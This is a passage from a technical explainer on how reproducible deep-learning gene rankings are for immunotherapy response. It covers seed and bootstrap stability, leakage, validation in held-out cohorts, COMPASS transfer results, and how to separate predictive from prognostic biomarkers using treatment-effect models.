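| Small | Large | Check the retraining. The old model did well without these genes, so a new one should be able to as well. Poor tuning, too few patients or an unlucky run could explain the loss. |
| Small | Small | Neither the old model nor a new one needs these genes. They may still be linked to response if other genes carry the same information. |

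## Repeating the ranking in new training runs and held-out cohorts

Researchers can't tell from a single training run how much of a gene ranking is due to chance, because an equally accurate model might rank different genes first. The scores depend on the network's random starting weights, which patients joined the study, and choices such as the architecture and the attribution method. Researchers can vary all of these with the data they already have, but they need new cohorts to test whether a ranking holds for other hospitals, laboratories and cancer types.

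### Measuring how well two rankings agree

For two top lists of *n* genes that share *k* of them, the Jaccard index that Grundy used is

J = k/(2n − k)

Two lists of 50 genes with a Jaccard index of 0.2 share about 17 genes, since 17/(100 − 17) ≈ 0.2. That is about 100 times the overlap expected by chance, because two random lists of 50 from 15,000 genes would share 50 × 50/15,000 ≈ 0.17 genes on average. Part of the ranking is therefore repeatable, but about two thirds of the genes in each list are missing from the other, so it would be unwise to base a laboratory project on any single gene.

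The index needs a chance level for comparison because longer lists overlap more by chance. Two random lists of 5,000 genes from the same 15,000 would share 1,667 on average, which also gives an index of 0.2.

Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking. If *d* is the difference between a gene's two ranks and *N* is the number of genes, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(N(N² − 1))

Suppose one run ranks five genes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks the same genes 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. With thousands of genes, ρ depends very little on the top of the list. If the top 50 of 15,000 genes swapped ranks with 50 random genes from further down, the two top-50 lists would share no genes, but ρ would still be about 0.99.

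Neither measure accounts for co-expression. If *CD8A* makes the list in one run and *GZMB* in the next, the Jaccard index is lower, although both rankings may reflect the same T-cell signal. Adding up the signed scores within each group of co-expressed genes and comparing the totals between runs shows whether the runs differ in the signal or only in which gene represents it. The sign of each gene's score needs a separate check, because a gene can rank high in two runs while pushing the prediction toward response in one and away from it in the other.

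### New seeds and resampled patients

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's avoidable error into three parts. Approximation error arises when the architecture can't represent the true relationship, estimation error comes from having a limited number of patients, and optimisation error comes from randomness in training. Retraining with new seeds on the same patients reveals only the optimisation error. In a response cohort of a few hundred people, the estimation error is probably larger, so a ranking that stays stable across twenty seeds may still depend heavily on which patients were in the cohort.

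Researchers usually vary the patients by drawing bootstrap samples. Each sample has as many patients as the cohort, drawn with replacement, so it contains about 63% of the individuals, some more than once. A reasonable plan is to draw 100 samples, repeat every gene filter and tuning step on each with a new seed, and report how often each gene reaches the top 50. A gene that does so in 95 runs deserves more attention than one that does so in 30, even if their average scores are equal.

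These checks still overstate how reproducible a ranking is, because the samples overlap. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their patients. Rankings from two separate studies, which have no patients in common, usually agree much less.

Breast cancer researchers ran into this problem twenty years ago, when two well-known lists of 70 and 76 genes for predicting outcome turned out to share only three. In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) reanalysed the data behind the 70-gene list and found that choosing genes from different subsets of the same patients gave many different lists that predicted about equally well. They explained that many genes correlated with survival to a similar degree, and that each gene's correlation fluctuated strongly from one subset of patients to another, so the top-ranked genes changed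 with the subset.

In *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list for predicting outcome in cancer* (2006), Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany estimated that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients for two lists to share half their genes. The number would differ for checkpoint inhibitors, since it depends on how strongly genes are associated with the outcome. But even COMPASS had outcomes for only 1,133 patients, from 16 cohorts.

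### A benchmark with 300,000 people

More data doesn't remove the effect of the seed. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a health research database. The networks used these variants rather than gene activity as inputs, but the dataset had about a thousand times as many people as IMvigor210.

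In a study of height, researchers trained ten networks on the same people, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. For each variant, they divided the standard deviation of its average absolute score across the ten networks by the mean. The median of this ratio for integrated gradients was 0.46, so a typical variant's score varied between runs by nearly half its average size. Most variants probably have little effect on height, and the top-ranked ones may be steadier than this median suggests. Averaging the scores of ten networks would cut the variation to about 0.46/√10 = 0.15.

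Reynolds and Pan also planted 400 artificial variants with known links to height. Some were additive, with an effect that grows with each copy, some were dominant, which need only one copy to have an effect, and some were recessive, which need two. The rest came in pairs that affected height only in combination. The table shows what share of each kind ranked in the top 1% of all variants. "Smoothing" means averaging the scores over several copies of the input with random noise added.

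| Ranking method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 100% | 39% | 1% | 20% |
| IG with smoothing | 100% | 99% | 24% | 21% |
| Plain gradient | 100% | 99% | 16% or less | 20% |
| Testing each variant separately | 100% | 83% | 0% | 0% |

IG's poor result for dominant variants probably comes from the baseline, which was the most common version of every variant. Only 10% to 14% of people carried a planted dominant variant. Everyone else matched the baseline and got a score of zero, which pulled the average down. Smoothing adds noise, so these people no longer match the baseline, which would explain why it helped so much. DeepLIFT and a form of expected gradients used the same baseline and gave nearly the same figures as IG, with and without smoothing.

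Smoothing raised recovery of dominant variants from 39% to 99% but barely changed the variation between runs, which went from 0.46 to 0.43. A researcher who checked only stability would have judged the two rankings almost equally good. More training runs wouldn't have revealed the low recovery either, because every run used the same baseline.

The patient data can also produce stable errors. A gene that predicts response only because of one hospital's laboratory kit will rank high with every seed and in nearly every bootstrap sample. Such errors make stability only weak evidence for a ranking, though instability is still good evidence against one.

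The plain gradient had the best combined score for recall, precision and stability in this benchmark, but that is not a reason to prefer it for response models. In Grundy's test on tumour types, replacing the genes that the plain gradient ranked highest hardly affected the predictions.

### Averaging over many models

Averaging makes rankings more stable almost by definition. Janizek (2022), in *Understanding Biomedical Machine Learning Models*, tested whether it also makes them more correct, using 240 datasets in which the inputs that determined the outcome were known. The inputs were independent, correlated in groups, or real gene expression from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Janizek generated each outcome from randomly chosen inputs, using rules that ranged from a simple sum to combinations of genes, and measured how early those inputs appeared in each ranking. All five ranking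 methods were perfect when the inputs were independent and the rule was a simple sum. With real expression data, all five tended to do poorly, and results varied widely between datasets.

Prediction accuracy helped to choose a type of model for gene discovery, but it didn't help to choose among models of the same type. Janizek trained 20 linear models, 20 neural networks and 20 sets of boosted trees on resampled versions of one dataset, then did the same for another. Across all 60 models for each dataset, lower prediction error went with better gene discovery (correlations of −0.77 and −0.82). Within each type of model, the six correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.19 and none was significant. Twenty models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the six values average almost exactly zero.

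Averaging did work. The similarity between attributions from different resamples, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, rose from 0.77 to 0.98. That rise alone proves little. If single models have a similarity of *c*, and what they don't share is independent noise, two averages of *B* models have a similarity of

c/(c + (1 − c)/B)

With c = 0.77 and B = 15, this is 0.98, regardless of whether the part the models share is right. The averaged models also found more of the true inputs, which is stronger evidence. This gain appeared with both IG and SHAP, and better prediction didn't account for it. Janizek's explanation is that accidental correlates differ from run to run and cancel out, while true signals remain.

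You can't use averaging to choose between genes that carry the same information. If half the models rely on *CD8A* and the other half on an almost identical gene, the average splits the attribution between them.

Because IG is linear, averaging the models' IG scores is equivalent to explaining the average of their outputs. Averaging scores for logits therefore explains the average logit, not the average probability. The equivalence also requires taking absolute values only after averaging, so that opposite scores from different models can cancel.

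The two approaches differ for deletion with retraining. Paillard and colleagues prove that it is better to measure the loss in the averaged model than to average the losses of its members. With squared error, and apart from noise due to the limited number of test patients, the mistake in the estimated importance shrinks by the factor

ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

where ρ is now the correlation between the models' outputs. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would cut the mistake to 55% of its size. The gain is much smaller when the researcher replaces a gene's values without retraining, because the same model then makes both predictions and most of its error cancels.

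Researchers tested model averaging on blood proteins and body mass index in 46,382 UK Biobank participants. Averaging ten models raised the share of variation explained from 0.54 to 0.62. Two proteins with known roles in insulin regulation, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, stood out when the researchers measured importance in the averaged model. When they instead averaged the importance scores from the ten separate models, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero.

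### Agreement between attribution methods

Changing the attribution method is a different test from retraining the model or using a new cohort, because the model and the patients stay the same. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) compared IG, the plain gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and GNNExplainer, which searches for a small part of the input that preserves the prediction. They used graph neural networks, in which each gene's representation includes information from its neighbours in a protein interaction network.

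The first tests used artificial networks of 8 to 12 genes in which the location of the signal was known. When a single gene determined the outcome, the plain gradient always ranked it first, while IG and LRP did so 70% of the time. When five of twelve genes formed an active pathway, IG and LRP put 72% of their total score on those five, GNNExplainer 50% and the plain gradient 46%. The plain gradient therefore did barely better than scoring all twelve genes equally, which would have put 42% on those five. The best method depends on how the signal is spread across genes, which nobody knows in advance for treatment response.

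Higgins and colleagues then explained a classifier that had a balanced accuracy of 89.7% and was trained on 1,222 breast samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas. They gave each gene a "hub score", which is high when attributions are large among the gene's near neighbours and fall with distance, and looked for pathways among the top 100 genes for each method. The top genes were linked to protein production for IG, signalling between nerve cells for the plain gradient, and the breakdown of drugs and toxins for LRP. GNNExplainer gave no consistent result. Someone who used only one method would not have seen how much the biological interpretation depended on that choice.

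To address this, Higgins and colleagues combined the rankings, and the combined list pointed to pathways with well-known roles in breast cancer. But they had designed the hub score around the pattern they saw at four known cancer genes, *TP53*, *BRCA1*, *ESR1* and *MYC*. They then tuned the methods' weights and judged the result by how high the same four genes ranked, which weakens the evidence for the combination. Even so, only *TP53* and *BRCA1* ranked higher than they had with IG alone.

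They also report that combining the methods reduced a bias towards genes with many known interactions. The number of interactions explained 19.6% of the variance in IG's hub scores but only 2.3% of the variance in the combined scores. However, the rank correlation with the number of interactions matters more because the output is a ranking, and by that measure the bias grew slightly, from 0.72 for IG to 0.79 for the tuned combination. Methods applied to the same network can share its biases, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

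### The order of work in a new cohort

A held-out cohort is a group of patients from another study whose data were not used to train or choose the model. The order of the steps matters when using one.

1. Freeze the model, the preprocessing, the baseline and the output to explain. Write down the list of top genes, with the expected sign for each.
2. Test the predictions. Report the AUC with an interval, and compare the predicted chances of response with the actual response rate.
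3. If the predictions hold up, recompute the IG scores with the frozen model and baseline, and compare signs and ranks with the original ones.
4. If the cohort is large enough, train a new model on it alone and compare the two rankings.

The researcher checks the model's predictions in the new cohort before computing attributions, because if the model fails there, the attribution scores explain only its mistakes. Writing down the gene list beforehand prevents the researcher from keeping whichever genes happen to look good.

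In step 3, agreement between cohorts does not confirm the ranking. The model's weights are frozen, and genes that vary widely in one cohort tend to vary widely in the next, so a ranking by absolute scores will look much the same in the new cohort even if none of the genes is related to response there.

The difference in average score between actual responders and non-responders is a better test because it uses the new outcomes. In a linear model, it is positive if the gene helps separate the two groups in the direction the model predicts. It also cancels any constant shift in a gene's readings, such as one caused by a different laboratory kit.

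Suppose 40 of the top 50 genes have a positive difference in the new cohort. If the genes were independent, chance would produce at least 40 about once in 84,000 tries. But if all 50 track the number of T cells, they will tend to be right or wrong together, so the result is closer to one coin toss than to 50. Shuffling the response labels in the new cohort gives a p-value that accounts for this correlation, and it takes seconds because nothing needs retraining.

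Only step 4 tests whether a new model would rank the same genes highly. It also requires the most patients, as the breast cancer lists showed.

### How information leaks from the test patients

Leakage occurs when information about the test patients reaches the model before the test. It makes both predictions and gene lists look better than they are. The worst form is choosing genes using all patients' outcomes, including those of the test patients.

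Suppose a cohort has 25 responders and 25 non-responders, and 15,000 genes that are pure noise. A researcher uses all 50 patients to pick the 50 genes that differ most between the groups, before splitting the patients for cross-validation. Each chosen gene will differ by at least 0.8 standard deviations by chance. If the 50 genes are added into one score, each with the sign that favours response, the groups' average scores will differ by more than five standard deviations. A model trained on these genes will classify the held-back patients almost perfectly, because their outcomes helped to choose the genes. In new patients, its AUC would be 0.5. Choosing the genes again in each fold, using only the training patients, removes the error.

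Preprocessing can also leak information from the test patients. Standardising genes with the mean and standard deviation of the pooled cohorts lets test patients influence the inputs, though usually not by much, because it doesn't use their outcomes. Batch correction is riskier because some programs can take the response label and preserve differences associated with it while removing differences between laboratories. If the researcher supplies the test patients' labels, the corrected expression values will contain information about those labels.

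Standardising the new cohort by its own mean doesn't reveal outcomes to the model, but it removes the average difference between the new cohort and the training cohort. If the new cohort has more T-cell-rich tumours, the model can't predict a higher response rate for it. This method also can't be used for a single patient in a clinic.

Other leaks are easier to overlook. The same patients may appear in two public datasets under different names. A team may also test ten versions of a model on the held-out cohort and publish the best one, which makes that cohort part of the training process.

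### How well COMPASS and BioCOMPASS transfer

Shen and colleagues tested how well COMPASS predicted response in each of their 16 cohorts after fine-tuning it on the other 15. They compared it with 22 earlier methods, most of them scores based on a few genes. Two versions of COMPASS did best, one that fine-tuned only the final classifier and one that fine-tuned the concept layers as well. On average they beat the runner-up by 8.5% in precision, the share of predicted responders who did respond, and by 15.7% in the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all cut-offs. In the six smallest cohorts, two older scores beat COMPASS on some measures.

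A harder test held out every patient with a given cancer type or treatment. About 70% of patients overall were non-responders, so the accuracies mean little unless compared with the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome. The last column shows this baseline, calculated from the response rates.

| Group left out | Patients | COMPASS accuracy | Always predicting the more common outcome |
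|---|---|---|---|
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 102 | 76.5% | 63% |
| Stomach cancer | 45 | 83.7% | 73% |
| Patients on pembrolizumab | 259 | 71% | 64% |
| Patients on CTLA-4 inhibitors alone | 57 | 70.8% | 67% |
| Patients on ipilimumab and pembrolizumab | 25 | 85.3% | 64% |

COMPASS beat the simple rule every time, by 4 to 21 percentage points. The largest gain was measured in only 25 patients, and the 95% interval for that accuracy extends about 14 points either way. The preprint gives a second figure for CTLA-4 inhibitors, 76.1%.

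Shen and colleagues then trained on one cohort at a time and tested on each of the others, for a total of 16 × 15 = 240 transfers. They counted a transfer as successful if the accuracy exceeded a reference accuracy for the target cohort, after adjusting for the number of tests. The version of COMPASS that adjusts only the final classifier succeeded in 163 transfers (68%), and the best earlier method succeeded in 130 (54%). The 240 results are not independent, because each cohort is involved in 30 of them, so one unusual cohort can shift the total substantially. Nearly a third of the COMPASS transfers failed, which is a reason for caution when inferring biology from a model trained on a single study.

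A version of COMPASS trained without patients from IMvigor210 classified only 42 of that trial's 298 patients, about one in seven, as likely responders. After a year, 86% of them were alive, compared with 40% of the rest, which is a large gap for a held-out cohort.

A model can also rank patients well in a new cohort but use the wrong cut-off for predicting response. For 89 kidney cancer patients treated with atezolizumab, a COMPASS model tuned on a broad mix of cohorts wrongly predicted response in 41.8% of non-responders. Further tuning on other patients treated with the same drug reduced this to 8.5%. The AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so step 2 also compares predicted and actual response rates.

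In *BIOCOMPASS*, Hashim, Soboczenski and Cairns (2026) provide a partial independent check of COMPASS. They could obtain only eight of the 16 cohorts, so they retrained the model on those, leaving out one cohort at a time. Its average accuracy was 63%. Its average AUC was 0.71, which is well above chance, but predictions for individual patients remain far from certain.

BioCOMPASS, their extension, gives the model information about which protein the drug blocks. During training, it also pushes the model's internal values towards established measures, such as estimates of each sample's cell types. The average AUC rose to 0.74 and accuracy to 70%, with the treatment information helping most. In cohorts of more than 50 patients, however, the share of actual responders it identified fell from 62% to 55%.

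Hashim and colleagues give intervals of ±0.03 for the AUC of COMPASS and ±0.01 for that of BioCOMPASS, but these cover only the variation between four random seeds and don't reflect the number of patients in each cohort. The gain of 0.03 may be real, but intervals that also accounted for the sampling of patients would be wider.

### A failure in psychiatry

Leaving out whole cohorts matters because testing within one study can be misleading. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (*Science*, 2024), Chekroud and colleagues tested models on data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. The models predicted patients' outcomes accurately within the trial they were trained on but did no better than chance in the other trials. Training on several trials to predict outcomes in the one left out didn't help.

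Those models used clinical information rather than gene expression, and the severity of psychiatric symptoms is harder to measure than the size of a tumour. COMPASS has also done better than chance in most new cohorts, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But it shows that cross-validation within a single trial, even without leakage, can't replace testing in a second trial. An IG ranking from one of the failed models might well have been stable across folds, because the trial-specific patterns the model had learned were present in every fold.

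### The cost of small cohorts

Many held-out cohorts are too small to settle anything. Suppose one has 8 responders and 17 non-responders, and a model reaches an AUC of 0.70. A standard approximation for the variance of an AUC of *A*, with n₁ responders and n₂ non-responders, is

[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)]/(n₁n₂)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Here Q₁ is 0.538 and Q₂ is 0.576, so the variance is 0.0142 and the standard error 0.119. The 95% interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.93, which includes both a useless model and an excellent one. Narrowing it to 0.05 either side would take about 550 patients if 30% of them responded. Six of the 16 COMPASS cohorts have fewer than 30 patients, which is presumably why Shen and colleagues grouped cohorts by size when they reported performance.

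Results for single genes are less reliable. Litchfield and colleagues' pooled odds ratio for *CXCL13* was 1.38 per standard deviation, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.32 standard deviations between responders and non-responders. With 8 patients in one group and 17 in the other, the standard error of that difference is 0.43. A gene with a real association of this strength would therefore have the wrong sign in about 23% of such cohorts, compared with less than 1% of cohorts the size of IMvigor210. Whether a gene's sign holds or flips in a cohort of 25 is thus poor evidence for or against it.

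Pooling estimates from several small cohorts helps more than counting how many agree. The researcher estimates each gene's difference within each cohort, then averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Because each estimate comes from a single cohort, differences between cohorts in response rate or laboratory kit can't create an association.

### Why a successful prediction doesn't validate each gene

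Even in a large cohort, the AUC tests the model's output as a whole. Suppose gene A differs by one standard deviation between responders and non-responders, and gene B is independent noise. A model that uses only gene A has an AUC of 0.76. A model that uses A + 0.5B puts a third of its weight on noise, but its AUC is still 0.74. Gene B's typical IG score would be half of gene A's, which is high enough to place it on many lists of top genes, and the AUC in an ordinary validation cohort would not show that it contributes nothing.

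A response model trained on thousands of genes could predict well in every new cohort because twenty of them track T cells, while the unfamiliar genes that made the ranking interesting add nothing. Researchers therefore have to validate each gene individually, for example by testing whether its expression differs between responders and non-responders in the new cohort, with a correction for the number of genes on the list they chose in advance. Testing 50 preselected genes needs a much milder correction than testing 15,000. A gene that passes is associated with response in a second group of patients, though it may still only mark the T cells in the tumour.

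### What to report

TRIPOD+AI, published in the *BMJ* in 2024, is a 27-item reporting checklist for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models using regression or machine learning. Researchers who follow it report where the data came from, who was eligible, how they defined and measured the outcome, how they chose the sample size, and how they handled missing values. They also explain how they prepared the inputs, built the model and divided the data, and give performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. If they test a model on new data, they describe how those patients, settings and outcomes differ from the original ones. The checklist also covers access to the model, code and data.

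A study that publishes a gene ranking should add the details a reader would need to repeat it:

- the baseline profile itself, as a file, and the output explained
- the number of seeds and patient resamples, with each gene's frequency in the top list
- the Jaccard index between runs, next to its chance level
- the frozen gene list with expected signs, dated before anyone analysed the new cohort
- the result for every gene on that list, including those that failed

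## Telling genes that mark benefit from genes that mark prognosis

A gene that is associated with response in every new cohort may still not help doctors choose a treatment, because it may be only a prognostic marker, which indicates how well a patient will do regardless of treatment. A predictive marker indicates how much more a patient will benefit from one treatment than from another. Oncologists use "predictive" only in this narrow sense, so a gene can help a model predict response without being a predictive marker.

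### Two genes with identical treated arms

Suppose a randomised trial compares a checkpoint inhibitor with chemotherapy. The table shows response rates for two invented genes, each highly expressed in half the patients.

| Gene | Expression | Response on the inhibitor | Response on chemotherapy | Points added by the inhibitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | High | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| P | Low | 40% | 20% | 20 |
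| Q | High | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| Q | Low | 40% | 30% | 10 |

Gene P is prognostic because patients with high P respond more often on either treatment, and the inhibitor adds 20 points whether P is high or low. Patients with high and low Q respond equally often to chemotherapy, but those with high Q gain three times as much from the inhibitor. If the inhibitor were scarce or had severe side effects, a doctor could reasonably reserve it for patients with high Q, but would have no such reason to select patients by P.

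A model trained only on patients who received the inhibitor can't tell P from Q, because the two genes differ only in the chemotherapy column. For either gene, its best prediction is 60% when expression is high and 40% when it is low. With low expression as the baseline, IG gives either gene a score of 0.20 in every patient who expresses it highly.

*Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review, classes a model as prognostic if it is associated with better survival among patients who happened to receive a therapy. That is a safe default, but data from treated patients alone can't establish either prognosis or benefit. Gene Q, for example, shows the same pattern as gene P in the treated arm but has no link with outcome on chemotherapy.

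### Modelling the benefit instead of the response

The remedy is to model the benefit directly. Let Y(1) be the outcome a patient would have on the inhibitor and Y(0) the outcome on the comparison treatment. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) for patients with expression profile *x* is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x] = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)

where μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) are the expected outcomes on the two treatments. If the outcome is response, they are probabilities, and τ(x) is the last column of the table divided by 100. For gene Q, τ is 0.30 when expression is high and 0.10 when it is low.

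Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome under both treatments, so no dataset contains labels for τ. Randomisation addresses this by letting chance alone decide who receives which treatment, so patients in the control arm show what would have happened to similar patients in the treated arm had they received the control instead.

1. Find a randomised trial with a control arm and pretreatment expression data from both arms. Stored samples will do. *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma*, a review of bladder cancer markers, accepts a pre-planned analysis of archived samples from a randomised trial as strong evidence, provided another study replicates it.
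2. Train a model of τ(x), keeping some patients, or preferably a whole second trial, out of the training.
3. Compute IG scores for τ, rank the genes, and write down a short list with the expected direction for each.
4. In the new patients, test whether the treatment effect varies with each listed gene. This is called an interaction test.

Step 3 needs no new attribution method. As Crabbé, Curth and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability*, point out, linearity means that a gene's score for the difference equals the difference between its scores:

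IGᵢ(τ) = IGᵢ(μ₁) − IGᵢ(μ₀)

Gene P gets 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 and gene Q gets 0.20 − 0 = 0.20. The baseline must be the same for both arms, and the researcher should take absolute values only after subtracting.

The simplest way to model τ is to train one network on each arm and subtract their predictions, a design called a T-learner. Co-expressed genes can get misleading scores from this method. If the treated-arm network relies on *CD8A* and the control-arm network on *GZMB*, the subtraction gives *CD8A* a positive score and *GZMB* a negative one of similar size. Both genes would then look like markers of benefit, even if T cells are purely prognostic. Summing the signed scores within each group of co-expressed genes largely cancels this error.

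One can also train a single network on a stand-in for the missing label. In a trial that assigns half the patients to each arm, responders on the inhibitor get a value of 2, responders on chemotherapy get −2, and everyone else gets 0. Among patients with high Q, these values average 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.30, which is the treatment effect. The DR-learner ("doubly robust") uses predicted outcomes to reduce the noise in the values.

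### Whether the scores find the right genes

Crabbé and colleagues tested whether IG scores for τ identify the genes that determine benefit. These genes aren't known in real trials, so they took the expression of 100 genes in 9,659 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas and simulated everything else. They assigned each patient to treatment or control at random, with equal probability. Twenty randomly chosen genes affected the outcome equally in both arms, another 20 affected it only with treatment, and another 20 only without treatment. The last two groups both change the size of the benefit, so 40 of the 100 genes were predictive. They trained several kinds of network on 80% of the patients. In the other 20%, they measured the share of total absolute attribution that went to the predictive genes, which would be 40% if every gene scored equally.

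The share depended heavily on the strength of the predictive effects. When they were as strong as the prognostic effects, the attributions for τ went largely to the predictive genes in most of the networks. As the researchers weakened the predictive effects, down to a thousandth of their original strength, the share fell and more of the attribution went to prognostic genes. The same happened in three datasets on other subjects, and when the outcome depended on the inputs in a less linear way. Weak predictive effects are the realistic case, since researchers generally expect them to be smaller than prognostic ones. *Enhancing predictive imaging biomarker discovery through treatment effect analysis* (2024), which applies such models to images, also warns that strong prognostic markers can make estimates of treatment effects worse.

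A model that estimated τ accurately did not necessarily have good attributions. The S-learner, a single network that takes the treatment as an extra input, had the smallest error in τ when predictive effects were weak, but it was the worst at finding the predictive genes. When these effects are weak, a model that predicts almost the same benefit for everyone is nearly right, but its attributions give little information about which genes matter. Choosing a treatment-effect model by prediction error alone can therefore lead to one that is poor at gene discovery.

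Crabbé and colleagues also simulated doctors who tended to give the treatment to the patients most likely to benefit. This damaged the attributions more than any other kind of biased assignment, probably because patients within each arm then differed less in the predictive genes. A network that evened out the differences between the arms did even worse because it removed some of the information about who benefits. Routine hospital records could have the same bias if doctors reserve checkpoint inhibitors for patients with high PD-L1.

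The benchmark favours IG in some ways. It had thousands of patients for 100 genes, and the simulated outcomes depended directly on those genes, with no unmeasured cell types. A real trial might have a few hundred patients and 15,672 genes.

SHAP gave nearly the same results as IG in this benchmark, but took much more computation. It also isn't obvious which model SHAP should explain when a method such as the DR-learner trains several in sequence. Svensson, Hermansson and colleagues (2026), in *Overview and Practical Recommendations on Using Shapley Values for Identifying Predictive Biomarkers*, propose a surrogate, which is a separate model that approximates the estimated benefits. SHAP then explains the surrogate, so the same procedure works for any treatment-effect model and takes less computation when there are many inputs. They used simulations to compare how well SHAP values from different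 treatment-effect models identify the true markers. However, a surrogate's explanations are only as good as its fit. Crabbé and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work that used simple models as stand-ins, and prefer to explain the original model. IG makes that practical for a differentiable network.

### The cost in patients and precision

Interaction tests need far more patients than tests of association. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level. Confirming that response on the inhibitor differs by 20 points between high and low Q takes about 190 patients, all on the inhibitor. Confirming that the *benefit* differs by 20 points takes about 710, because the estimate combines four response rates, each with its own error. With *n* patients in each of the four groups, its variance is

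(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7)/n = 0.90/n

and the required *n* is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.90/0.20² ≈ 177. Halving the difference to 10 points quadruples the total to about 2,800. Testing 50 listed genes with a Bonferroni correction, even at the full 20 points, takes about 1,540, which is more than all the treated patients in COMPASS's 16 cohorts.

Estimates of benefit for individual patients are even noisier. With the stand-in labels above, the network has to learn an average of 0.30 from values of 2, 0 and −2. *Data-driven controlled subgroup selection in clinical trials* (2025) notes that flexible treatment-effect models rarely come with statistical guarantees when the number of patients is limited.

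Simpler models are less flexible but make the uncertainty visible. *B-SLIM* (2026) writes the benefit as a weighted sum of the inputs and pairs of inputs. This gives an exact formula for each input's Shapley value (the quantity SHAP estimates), which splits each pair's contribution equally between its two members. The model produces a range of plausible weights, so each importance score has a range too. *Identification of prognostic and predictive biomarkers in high-dimensional data with PPLasso* describes a penalised regression that estimates prognostic and predictive effects together. It has been tried on gene expression but is designed for continuous outcomes. *A Flexible Approach for Predictive Biomarker Discovery* (2022) estimates how the benefit varies with one gene at a time and controls the false discovery rate. Researchers can use it to shorten the gene list before they train a network,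 but a gene can pass such a test merely because it is correlated with a predictive one.

#### The answer depends on the scale

Whether a gene is predictive can also depend on how the researcher measures the benefit. *Distinguishing prognostic and predictive biomarkers* gives a simple model with a treatment indicator *T* that is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest:

f(X, T) = α₁X₁ + α₂X₂ + (β₂X₂ + β₃X₃)T

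X₁ is prognostic, X₃ is predictive, and X₂ is both. For a yes-or-no outcome, *f* can be the logit of the response probability. But a gene with no interaction on the logit scale can have one on the probability scale, and vice versa. The table compares the inhibitor's effect on P and Q patients in percentage points and as an odds ratio, which is the odds of response on the inhibitor divided by the odds on chemotherapy.

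| Gene | Points added, high / low | Odds ratio, high / low |
|---|---|---|
| P | 20 / 20 | 2.25 / 2.67 |
| Q | 30 / 10 | 3.50 / 1.56 |

Gene Q is predictive whether benefit is measured in percentage points or odds ratios. Gene P is purely prognostic in percentage points, but in odds ratios the inhibitor works slightly better in patients with low P. P's IG score is 0 if the output is the difference in probabilities and −0.17 if it is the difference in logits.

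Both scales are valid, but percentage points are more useful for choosing a treatment because they translate into extra responders per hundred patients. For treatment effects, it is therefore better to explain the difference in probabilities than the difference in logits, even though logits are the better default for ranking genes in an ordinary response model. The researcher should choose the scale before looking at the results. If the drug helps one marker group and harms the other, that pattern appears on every scale, so it can't be an artifact of the scale chosen.

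### The Predictive Biomarker Modeling Framework

Arango-Argoty, Bikiel and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Predictive Biomarker Discovery With Contrastive Learning To Improve Clinical Trial Outcomes*, published in *Cancer Cell*, skip the estimate of τ. Their Predictive Biomarker Modeling Framework (PBMF) trains networks to sort patients into a marker-positive and a marker-negative group, so that the groups' survival differs as much as possible on the drug and as little as possible on the control treatment. The first preprint, *AI-based predictive biomarker discovery via contrastive learning retrospectively improves clinical trial outcome*, gives the details. Training minimises the ratio

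(separation between the groups in the control arm)/(separation between the groups in the treated arm)

where the separation is a log-rank statistic, a standard measure of how far apart two survival curves are. An optional penalty keeps the positive group from becoming too small. The program averages many networks trained on different subsets of patients and inputs, and can then discard the networks that disagree with the rest and condense the remainder into a short decision tree.

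This ratio favours markers like gene Q, which don't separate patients in the control arm at all. Suppose patients with high and low R have response rates of 70% and 30% on the inhibitor, and 40% and 30% on chemotherapy. The benefit differs by 30 points between the two groups, compared with 20 for Q, but R has a worse ratio because it also separates patients in the control arm. The preprint acknowledges that the method tends to miss such markers.

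In the main test, the researchers trained PBMF on POPLAR, a phase 2 lung cancer trial, and applied it to OAK, a phase 3 trial. Both trials compared atezolizumab with the chemotherapy drug docetaxel. The inputs were clinical measurements and mutations in tumour DNA from blood, not gene expression. The table shows hazard ratios with 95% intervals. Each hazard ratio is the death rate on atezolizumab divided by the death rate on docetaxel.

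| Marker and trial | Marker-positive patients | Marker-negative patients |
|---|---|---|
| Networks, POPLAR (training) | 0.33 (0.21–0.52) | 2.23 (1.33–3.74) |
| Networks, OAK (test) | 0.61 (0.48–0.76) | 0.82 (0.60–1.13) |
| Decision tree, OAK (test) | 0.55 (0.43–0.70) | 0.86 (0.64–1.16) |
| Virtual twins, OAK (test) | 0.70 (0.53–0.92) | 0.62 (0.48–0.80) |

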